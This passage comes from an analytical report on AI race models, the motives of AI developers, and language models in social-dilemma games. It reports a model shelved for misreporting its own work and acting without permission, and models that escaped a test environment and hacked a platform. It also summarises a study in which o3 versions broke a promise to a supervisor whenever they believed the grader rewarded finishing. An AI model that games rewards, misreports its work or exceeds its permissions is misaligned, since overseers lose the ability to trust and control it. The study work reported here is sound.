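A purely selfish company can have an enmity, e, of 1 without any malice if a rival's success would ruin it as surely as a disaster would. The formula can also represent concern for outsiders, which lowers e by making a disaster worse compared with losing. Suppose a selfish team values success at 10 and both losing and disaster at 0, so that e is 1. If the team also counts the harm a disaster does to other people as a loss of 10, success is worth 10, losing 0 and disaster −10. When these values are rescaled so that success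 is worth 1 and disaster 0, losing is worth 0.5, so e is 0.5. If both teams share this concern and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, the chance of disaster drops from 50 per cent to zero.

### Copying whoever does best

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams work out their best safety level. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces this reasoning with imitation. In its basic model, two players race over many rounds and choose SAFE or UNSAFE development in each. Safe development costs 1 per round, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. The players split a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. If nobody monitors them, the row player earns the following in each round:

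| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **UNSAFE** | 2.4 | 2 |

Both players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe, so this is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Any dilemma comes from the rest of the race. Whoever finishes first wins a prize, worth 10,000 in the main examples, and players who finish together share it. A player who is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all their earnings, and a player who is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

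Han and colleagues imagine a population of 100 players with three possible strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and tit-for-tat, which here starts safe. From time to time, a player compares earnings with another player and may switch to that player's strategy. The probability of switching is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (the other's earnings − own earnings))).

When β is 0, a player switches with probability one half, whatever the payoffs. When β is large, players almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less.

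In this model, material payoffs alone determine which strategies spread, so the population tends to end up behaving as strong egoists would, even though no company needs to be greedy or good at calculation. If a company plays safe out of conscience and earns less as a result, the others see only its low earnings and don't copy it.

In a short race, the prize matters much more than what players earn along the way. Unsafe players finish in two-thirds of the time, so two of them earn 1.5 times as much per round as two safe players, unless they suffer a setback. If p is the probability of a setback, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when 1 > 1.5 × (1 − p), that is, when p is above one third.

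Safe play spreads only when the risk is much higher. A safe player wins half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one, and does so 1.5 times as fast. In a population split equally between the two, safe players earn more only if 0.5 is greater than 1.5 × 1.5 × (1 − p), so the risk, p, must be above 78 per cent.

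| Chance of a setback | Best for the players together | What spreads | Han and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | Innovation zone |
| 33–78% | SAFE | UNSAFE | Dilemma zone |
| Above 78% | SAFE | SAFE | Compliance zone |

With five teams, the dilemma zone extends to 94 per cent, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from the rest.

In a very long race, the prize hardly matters and players care about their earnings in each round. Without monitoring, mutual safety is now better for the players only if p is above 50 per cent. But tit-for-tat players can hold off unsafe players whenever p is above 25 per cent, because unsafe players can exploit them for only one round. When p is between 25 and 50 per cent, the players are therefore more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking.

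That advice depends on their measure of welfare, the average earnings of the players. They also analyse setbacks that hurt a safe rival, but not ones that hurt people outside the race. If outsiders lose nine dollars for every dollar a developer loses in a setback, unsafe development in the short race is best for everyone together only if p is below 3.3 per cent, instead of 33 per cent. Most of the innovation zone then becomes part of the dilemma zone, because unsafe play still spreads there.

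Imitation describes product launches reasonably well, because they happen often and competitors can see the results. It describes a race to a catastrophic technology less well. In this model, players see careless competitors lose their earnings and learn to be careful in later races, but a large enough disaster might leave nobody to learn from it.

### What makes cooperation likelier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all then worked at OpenAI, asked what would help companies avoid such a race. They used "cooperating" to mean investing enough in safety while still competing in other ways. They derived five conditions that would help from the same comparison that gives the cooperation threshold. In that comparison, p is a company's estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate.

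| Condition | What changes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies are open about their plans and actions |
| Shared upside | R rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | S rises | A careful company keeps its customers when a rival cuts safety |
| Low advantage | T falls | Regulators fine a company that cuts safety |
| Shared downside | P falls | Courts make every careless company pay for the harm it does |

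How much these conditions help depends on the companies' motives. For a conditional cooperator in the 3-2-1-0 game who gets a bonus of 1.50 dollars from mutual cooperation, raising R or S by 50 cents, or lowering T or P by 50 cents, reduces the threshold from two thirds to one half. In a single round, a strong egoist would still defect after any one of these changes, even if it trusted the other player to cooperate, but would cooperate if defecting carried a fine of more than 1 dollar.

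Openness between companies may therefore be enough if their managers are conditional cooperators, while egoists need penalties or the prospect of future dealings. Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and customers keep drug companies from racing to the bottom on safety. These pressures may be weaker for AI, partly because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. In the made-up example, an egoist would keep the safety tests if a court could charge it for more than 8 per cent of other people's losses. But the bill would exceed 800 million dollars, on top of the 200 million the company had already lost, and a company that couldn't pay it would have less reason to be careful.

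Askell and colleagues usually treat companies as if they cared only about profit, "even though we do not find this plausible". The people who run, fund and work for companies also care how their products affect others. Askell and colleagues use pure profit-seeking as a worst case, much as Brennan and Buchanan use selfish officials, and they warn that treating companies this way can lead them to behave that way.

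In a race, however, some motives may be worse for safety than pure profit-seeking. A developer that sincerely wants to protect the public from a reckless rival may cut safety when a profit-seeker would not, and so may one that hates the idea of a particular rival winning. Askell and colleagues say that a company's motives other than profit will rarely push against responsible development, which seems right when the company's only choice is how safe to make its own product.

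### When self-interest favours a pause

The fifth condition, shared downside, can be strong enough to work even between players who do not care about each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two states deciding whether to pause the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant areas. Critics of a moratorium say that each state would gain by continuing whatever the other did, but Roussel and colleagues reply that this depends on how bad it would be to lose control of the technology. Two of the seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

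A state that pauses has no chance of losing control, while a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which is a catastrophe for both states. A safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C. Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so W is 1 and a rival's safe victory is worth 0.

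If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which gives it an expected utility of 0.5. If one state races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent in the model's low-uncertainty case. Its expected utility is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 1.6. If C is higher than that, a state does better to pause when its rival pauses.

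Pausing while a rival races is worthwhile for a state only if C is much higher, above about 8.9. Pausing reduces the state's own chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent, but it reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the rival will probably win and may lose control.

The table gives the ranges that follow from Roussel and colleagues' formulas for equally capable states.

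| | Only racing is stable | Racing and pausing are both stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, low uncertainty | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, higher uncertainty | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

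Higher uncertainty helps because it reduces how much a state can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. In the last row, a state that races against one that pauses raises its chance only to 68 per cent.

In the first row, the states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma when C is below 1.6. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, and each will pause if it is confident enough that the other will. Committed and inequality-averse players can also be in an assurance game, but these states are in one even though they care only about themselves, because whoever causes the catastrophe also suffers from it.

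A joint pause can be easier to reach when one state has a clear lead than when the two are equal. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low, and one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. When C is below about 1.4, both race. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting safety is its best chance of catching up. Above 3.6, both pause, and this is the only stable outcome.

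The argument that self-interest can favour a pause is sound, but the thresholds depend on the model's optimistic assumption that when both states pause, one of them still ends up with safe superintelligence. If a real moratorium only postponed the technology, a mutual pause might be worth less than 0.5. At a value of 0.3, the lowest C at which two equal states could both pause would rise from 1.6 to about 3.2.

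It is also unclear whose self-interest C measures. A state that counts its citizens' deaths as its own loss may easily put C above 8.9. A strongly egoist leader would count only their own losses, and might care more about winning the next election. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians also play games within each state, and that decisions depend on the loss they perceive.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find three similar ranges for two companies that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within a safety limit, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. Beyond the limit, the companies risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. They can "pace" by advancing together along the limit, or race at full speed.

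The ranges depend on how much growth the companies give up by pacing. Suppose pacing together lowers each company's profit growth by 10 percentage points a year compared with racing together, while a company that slows down alone gives up 20 points. Assume for simplicity that the risk is the same however far beyond the limit they go. If the risk of disaster is below 10 per cent a year, lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium. Between 10 and 20 per cent, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Above 20 per cent, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not.

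With these made-up growth rates, selfish companies would have no reason to pace until the yearly risk of disaster reached almost 10 per cent. The figure is so high because they would lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if companies counted any of society's losses.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. A company that can hide a more capable system for a while can get further ahead before its rival responds, so in the middle range pacing can fail if the delay is too long. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but in their model teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as in any repeated game, companies can threaten to race if a rival breaks the pace, and the threat works only if they find out in time.

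Selfish companies may race despite a shared danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also increases the risk, because the firms spend more of it on speed.

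### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play a version of the SAFE/UNSAFE game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and used data from 338 in their main regressions. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. The payoffs per round (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2) were the same as in Han and colleagues' game. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

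The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth 2 pounds, or each player got 50 if they tied. Only a winner or tied player could then lose everything. Their chance of doing so was the share of their moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Two players who always play safe tie and expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe also tie and expect (1 − p) × (50 + 9 × 2) = (1 − p) × 68 points each, where p is the cap. The study's supplement gives the other results for players who never change their move.

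| Cap on the risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Always safe against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the 10 per cent cap there is no social dilemma, because both players do better when both are always unsafe than when both are always safe. Mutual safety is better only when the cap is above about 13 per cent. Frequent unsafe play in the 10 per cent group is therefore not evidence that competition leads players to an outcome both would rather avoid.

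At the higher caps, a player who is unsafe throughout against a safe player earns less than the 59 points from mutual safety. A selfish player does better by being unsafe only once. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. Even at the 90 per cent cap, that player has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything and an expected score of about 99 points. An otherwise safe opponent can prevent this by answering an unsafe move with one of their own.

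Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies for selfish players. At the 10 and 60 per cent caps, the equilibrium strategies are to always play unsafe, or to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, so two players who follow them are unsafe in every round. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium strategy is tit-for-tat, and two players who follow it are never unsafe. The participants matched neither prediction, and from the second round on they chose the unsafe move 64 per cent of the time at the 10 per cent cap and 56 per cent of the time at the 60 and 90 per cent caps.

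The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected safer play at the 90 per cent cap than at the 60 per cent cap, but found no difference. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict their play in the race, but the choices did not predict it. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing earlier results. This group played less safely than the other two, but 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent at the 60 per cent cap and 43 per cent at the 90 per cent cap. Once the regressions allowed for nationality and other differences between the groups, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

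Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to follow their opponent. Among players who were roughly level and had just made a safe move, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. Conditional cooperators would do this, but selfish players who didn't want to lose the prize might too. Part of the association may also come from differences between pairs, since some pairs were unsafe throughout. In an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the effect of the opponent's last move was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

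The study offers weaker evidence for the effect in its title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just moved safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant in a similar version that left out players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to move unsafely again. Fear of falling behind is a plausible motive, but this experiment supports it only tentatively. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, have since run the same race with language models as the players.

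The risk in this experiment was also private, since a setback took the winner's earnings and harmed nobody else. The results are therefore evidence about how people respond to rivals, but not about how much they would slow down to protect outsiders. In the made-up example, other people's losses accounted for 100 million of the 102 million dollars of expected harm, and the experiment had no equivalent of those losses. Researchers could add one by making each setback also take money from someone outside the race.

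## What the conduct of AI developers reveals about their motives

Race models give each developer a single set of preferences, but a real developer is a company whose investors, founders, directors and staff want different things.

### A company is not a person

The made-up developer that stood to gain 8 million dollars overall by skipping its safety tests would run them if it weighted other people's losses at more than 8 per cent of its own. Suppose the decision is made by a vote of five directors whose weights are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 30 per cent. Their average weight of 9 per cent would be enough to run the tests, but three of the five are below 8 per cent and vote to skip them. Strong egoism correctly predicts the company's decision, though it describes only the two directors who give other people's losses no weight.

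Staff can also make a selfish board behave well. If safety researchers would resign over skipped tests, and replacing them would cost more than 8 million dollars, even five selfish directors would run the tests. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, which paused some work on its models in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the view of Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause served the company's interests partly because its researchers cared about more than their pay.

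A developer's legal structure affects whose motives count. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. At OpenAI, a 2025 restructuring gave investors and employees almost three-quarters of the control that its nonprofit had held, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company's mission statement no longer mentioned safety. But according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the nonprofit kept full control of safety and security decisions, under commitments that state Attorneys General had secured. A company might therefore act on different motives when it sets prices than when it decides whether a model is safe.

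### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model could complete harder tasks without human help than earlier models, but was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse than its predecessor about asking permission before going ahead, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

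A company that cared only about money could have made the same decision. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so another accident could have brought lawsuits or stricter laws. TechSpot notes that OpenAI announced its August slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

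The decision may also have required little sacrifice from OpenAI. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026), and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

The moral explanation is that researchers found the model unsafe and managers listened. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that five days before the announcement, chief executive Sam Altman had told the council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable. He may have meant it, but he also had a reputation to protect after saying it.

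The case is hard to interpret because the model's faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers. A better test would be a model that customers like but that endangers other people. OpenAI came closer to this in August, when it slowed the release of the first Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. The victims of hacking need not be OpenAI's customers, but courts and regulators might still have made the company pay for the damage. Internal documents could reveal more if they showed how much revenue managers expected to lose, and whether those managers considered harm to outsiders that the company would never have to pay for.

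OpenAI's published rules count against one moral explanation, that it would keep to its safety standards whatever its rivals did. In its 2025 safety framework, which it was rewriting by August 2026, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). A conditional cooperator might write such a clause, and so might a strong egoist who expected to deal with the same rivals for years.

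### Anthropic restricts a model, then releases one like it

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could use it to secure their software. It said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

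The restriction gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could use such a model, which is what a company that cared about outsiders would want. It was also good business, because withholding a model as too dangerous to release advertises the company that made it. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes part of the company's growth to Mythos, which it says found more than 10,000 flaws that software makers did not know about.

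Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, although the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic's caution therefore had some basis, which makes publicity a less likely motive than if the company had invented the danger. The growth does not prove that Anthropic restricted the model for money either. Profit may have been a standby cause in Pettit's sense, meaning that managers thought only about the danger but would have reconsidered if the restriction had started to make the company lose its lead.

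The timing of the June release could help to distinguish the moral explanation from the selfish one. The moral explanation would gain support if Anthropic opened access once its safeguards had passed a test it had set in April, and the selfish one if it did so because a rival was about to launch something similar. It would be more revealing if Anthropic kept its model restricted while a rival sold an equally capable one without safeguards.

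Outsiders may also mistake compliance with a government request for voluntary restraint. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Someone who saw only the slow release might have thought OpenAI had chosen it.

In August the two companies seemed to switch roles. OpenAI paused some work, while Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The companies may only have disagreed about how well their safeguards worked, so the switch does not necessarily mean that either company's values had changed.

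### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes a structure that leaves public shareholders almost no control. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share. They have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

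Before the filing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported Anthropic's argument that its unusual governance would protect safety commitments from stock market pressure. But founders who simply like being in charge would also want supervoting shares. The pledge is evidence against greed for money but not against a desire for power.

The trust is harder to explain by self-interest, because it takes the choice of most directors away from the founders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that the company's status as a public benefit corporation could also lead some investors to value the stock less. However, the trust's power can be amended. If directors chosen by the trust block a profitable release and the founders accept the decision, that will be stronger evidence of unselfish motives than any clause in the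 filing. Weakening the trust in response would be evidence of self-interest.

### Signing the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, shows how little a signature can reveal about a developer's motives. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the declaration remained open to new signatories, which may explain why the lists differ.

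Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training. They promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French group CeSIA criticised it as weak.

A strongly egoist company would sign a vague promise, because signing improves its reputation and the wording is easy to comply with. A company that takes promises seriously might also sign, or might refuse because the promise is too vague. Refusing is therefore poor evidence of selfishness. Later conduct would be more informative, especially if a signatory, without being legally required to, let outside evaluators publish results that hurt its sales.

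### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

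The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. Google and Meta (67) later stayed out of the Paris Call, while Cohere (43) signed it.

The averages hide large differences between promises.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
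|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test models for all the risks listed | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support initiatives that help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Strong egoism easily explains the first row, because a company that reports what its models can do is also advertising them. A company can keep a promise without publishing evidence of it, so the lower rows do not prove that companies broke their promises. The companies averaged only 17 per cent on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Even a selfish company wants to stop thieves from copying its product, and it has good reason not to publish how it does so. The low score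 may therefore reflect secrecy more than neglect. The average of 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is stronger evidence of neglect, because such rewards work only if people know about them.

Some scores are also too generous. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the indicators on watermarking them. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

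The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The members may care more about safety, but they are also among the richest and most closely watched developers, and the promises suit their business better than they suit companies that mostly use other people's models. The study didn't measure what the companies would have done without signing, so it can't show that the promises changed anything.

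### How far conduct can identify motive

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be caring or selfish, and that a caring company would shelve a deceptive model nine times in ten and a selfish company six times in ten. If the company shelves the model, the chance that it is caring rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. If the company instead makes a sacrifice so large that a caring company would make it half the time and a selfish company only one time in twenty, the chance rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

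Four independent acts of the weaker kind would raise it to about 84 per cent. But the acts of 2026 were not independent, because the same planned share sales, public alarm and threats of regulation gave companies a selfish reason for many of them. Caution would be better evidence of caring if a company chose it in secret or in a known last round, and companies preparing to go public are about as far as possible from those conditions. Leaks, court cases and former employees can reveal decisions that managers did not expect anyone to see. Even those decisions can mislead, since a company may supervise a dangerous test badly through incompetence rather than selfishness.

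The developers' conduct is hard to reconcile with always putting safety first, but it gives little reason to prefer one egoist assumption over the other. It fits behaviourally informed egoism well. A conditional cooperator, for instance, would be expected to adopt a clause about rivals like OpenAI's. But a far-sighted strong egoist could have done almost all the same things.

Developers' calls for binding rules do not establish their motives either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety commitments that are now voluntary, according to Mink in the newsletter The Rundown. In November OpenAI itself proposed shared standards, arguing that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). A conditional cooperator would welcome the assurance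 that others will be careful too. A strong egoist would also accept rules that bind its rivals, and might prefer rules that its rivals find harder to meet than it does.

### Why a rule-maker may not need to know

Since both kinds of developer can want the same rule, a government can often write it without deciding which kind it faces. In the made-up example, if inspectors catch half of the developers who skip the tests, any fine above 16 million dollars removes a strong egoist's gain from skipping them. A caring developer runs the tests anyway, so it never pays the fine. If the rule also applies to its rivals, the caring developer stops losing customers to companies that skip the tests.

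Motives matter more where inspectors can't see what a company does, or where a weak rule might crowd out the concern the company's staff already have. They also matter when a rule gives somebody discretion. For example, Anthropic's founders can use their votes to protect safety from impatient shareholders, or to protect themselves from criticism, so anyone who approves of the arrangement is relying on a judgement of their character.

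The duty to be able to shut down a model needs no such judgement. The companies that signed the Paris Call promised to have that ability. A US bill that Rep. Ted Lieu's office has promoted would make it compulsory for AI companies. If it passed, Google and Meta would have to comply, even though they could decline to sign the declaration.

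## How AI agents behave in social dilemmas

An AI agent can cheat even if its developer cares about the public, or give away customers' money even if its developer is greedy. Predicting what agents do therefore requires evidence about the agents themselves, and a decision about what self-interest means for a system with no financial needs of its own.

Suppose Ann sends an AI agent to play one round of the 3-2-1-0 game against Ben, and she keeps whatever it wins. The agent's "interest" could be any of four things.

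| What counts as the agent's interest | What Ann's agent would do |
|---|---|
| The payoff its instructions name | Defect if Ann tells it to win as much as it can, and cooperate if she tells it to maximise the total for both players |
| The interest of the person it acts for | Defect if Ann cares only about the money, but perhaps cooperate if Ben is her friend |
| The reward from its training | Make whichever move it expects a grader to score highly |
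| A goal of its own | Make whichever move serves that goal, such as getting more people to use it |

If Ann tells her agent to win as much as it can and it defects, it is following her instructions, though Ben loses as much as he would to a strong egoist. If it lets Ben take the money instead, it gives up Ann's money rather than its own. Anyone who calls a model selfish or generous should therefore say whose payoff it was playing for.

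### Playing for the grader

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

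In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve such a claim in its prompt, or recognise it as a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

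| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If reward is the payoff, the late version nearly fits the definition of a strong egoist, since it kept or broke its word depending on which earned more reward. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also made it much more responsive to the grader. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

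The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that customers used. The experiment also can't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, because a model might think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

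Reward-seeking would make experimental games harder to interpret. A reward-seeking model might cooperate in a researcher's Prisoner's Dilemma because it expects a grader to approve, much as some people give more when somebody is watching.

### Early models cooperated

The first language models that researchers tested in these games mostly cooperated. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment by Nicoló Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that defected at random. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), all three cooperated at least as much as a typical person, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seldom retaliated if the opponent defected only occasionally. A selfish player who realised that the opponent was moving at random would have defected every time, because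 cooperating could not change what the opponent did.

After the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, as in the grim trigger strategy. A patient strong egoist might do the same, but so might players who are not strong egoists, so GPT-4's unforgiving play is not evidence of selfishness.

### Reasoning models contributed less

In 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary models in public goods games, each played by seven agents running on the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. The game increased each group's contributions by 60 per cent and divided the total equally among its members.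 The prompt gave the agents the rules and the history but no goal.

Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and those running on the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3, so the Llama agents were about as cooperative as people who had the same chance to punish. To enforce cooperation, people punished more than they rewarded, while the Llama agents almost only rewarded. A reward transfers one token from the giver to the receiver, so it adds nothing to the group's wealth.

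More reasoning did not always mean smaller contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. At the highest setting, though, it earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each agent would have had if none had contributed or paid for sanctions.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran single-round games 100 times with each of eight models or settings. Each pair of rows below shows a model without extended reasoning, then its counterpart with extended reasoning.

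| Model | Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributed to the public good | Average share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 50% |
| o1 | 16% | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96% | 93% | 32% |

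Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in every pair, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Claude's cooperation rate barely changed, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma even without extended reasoning.

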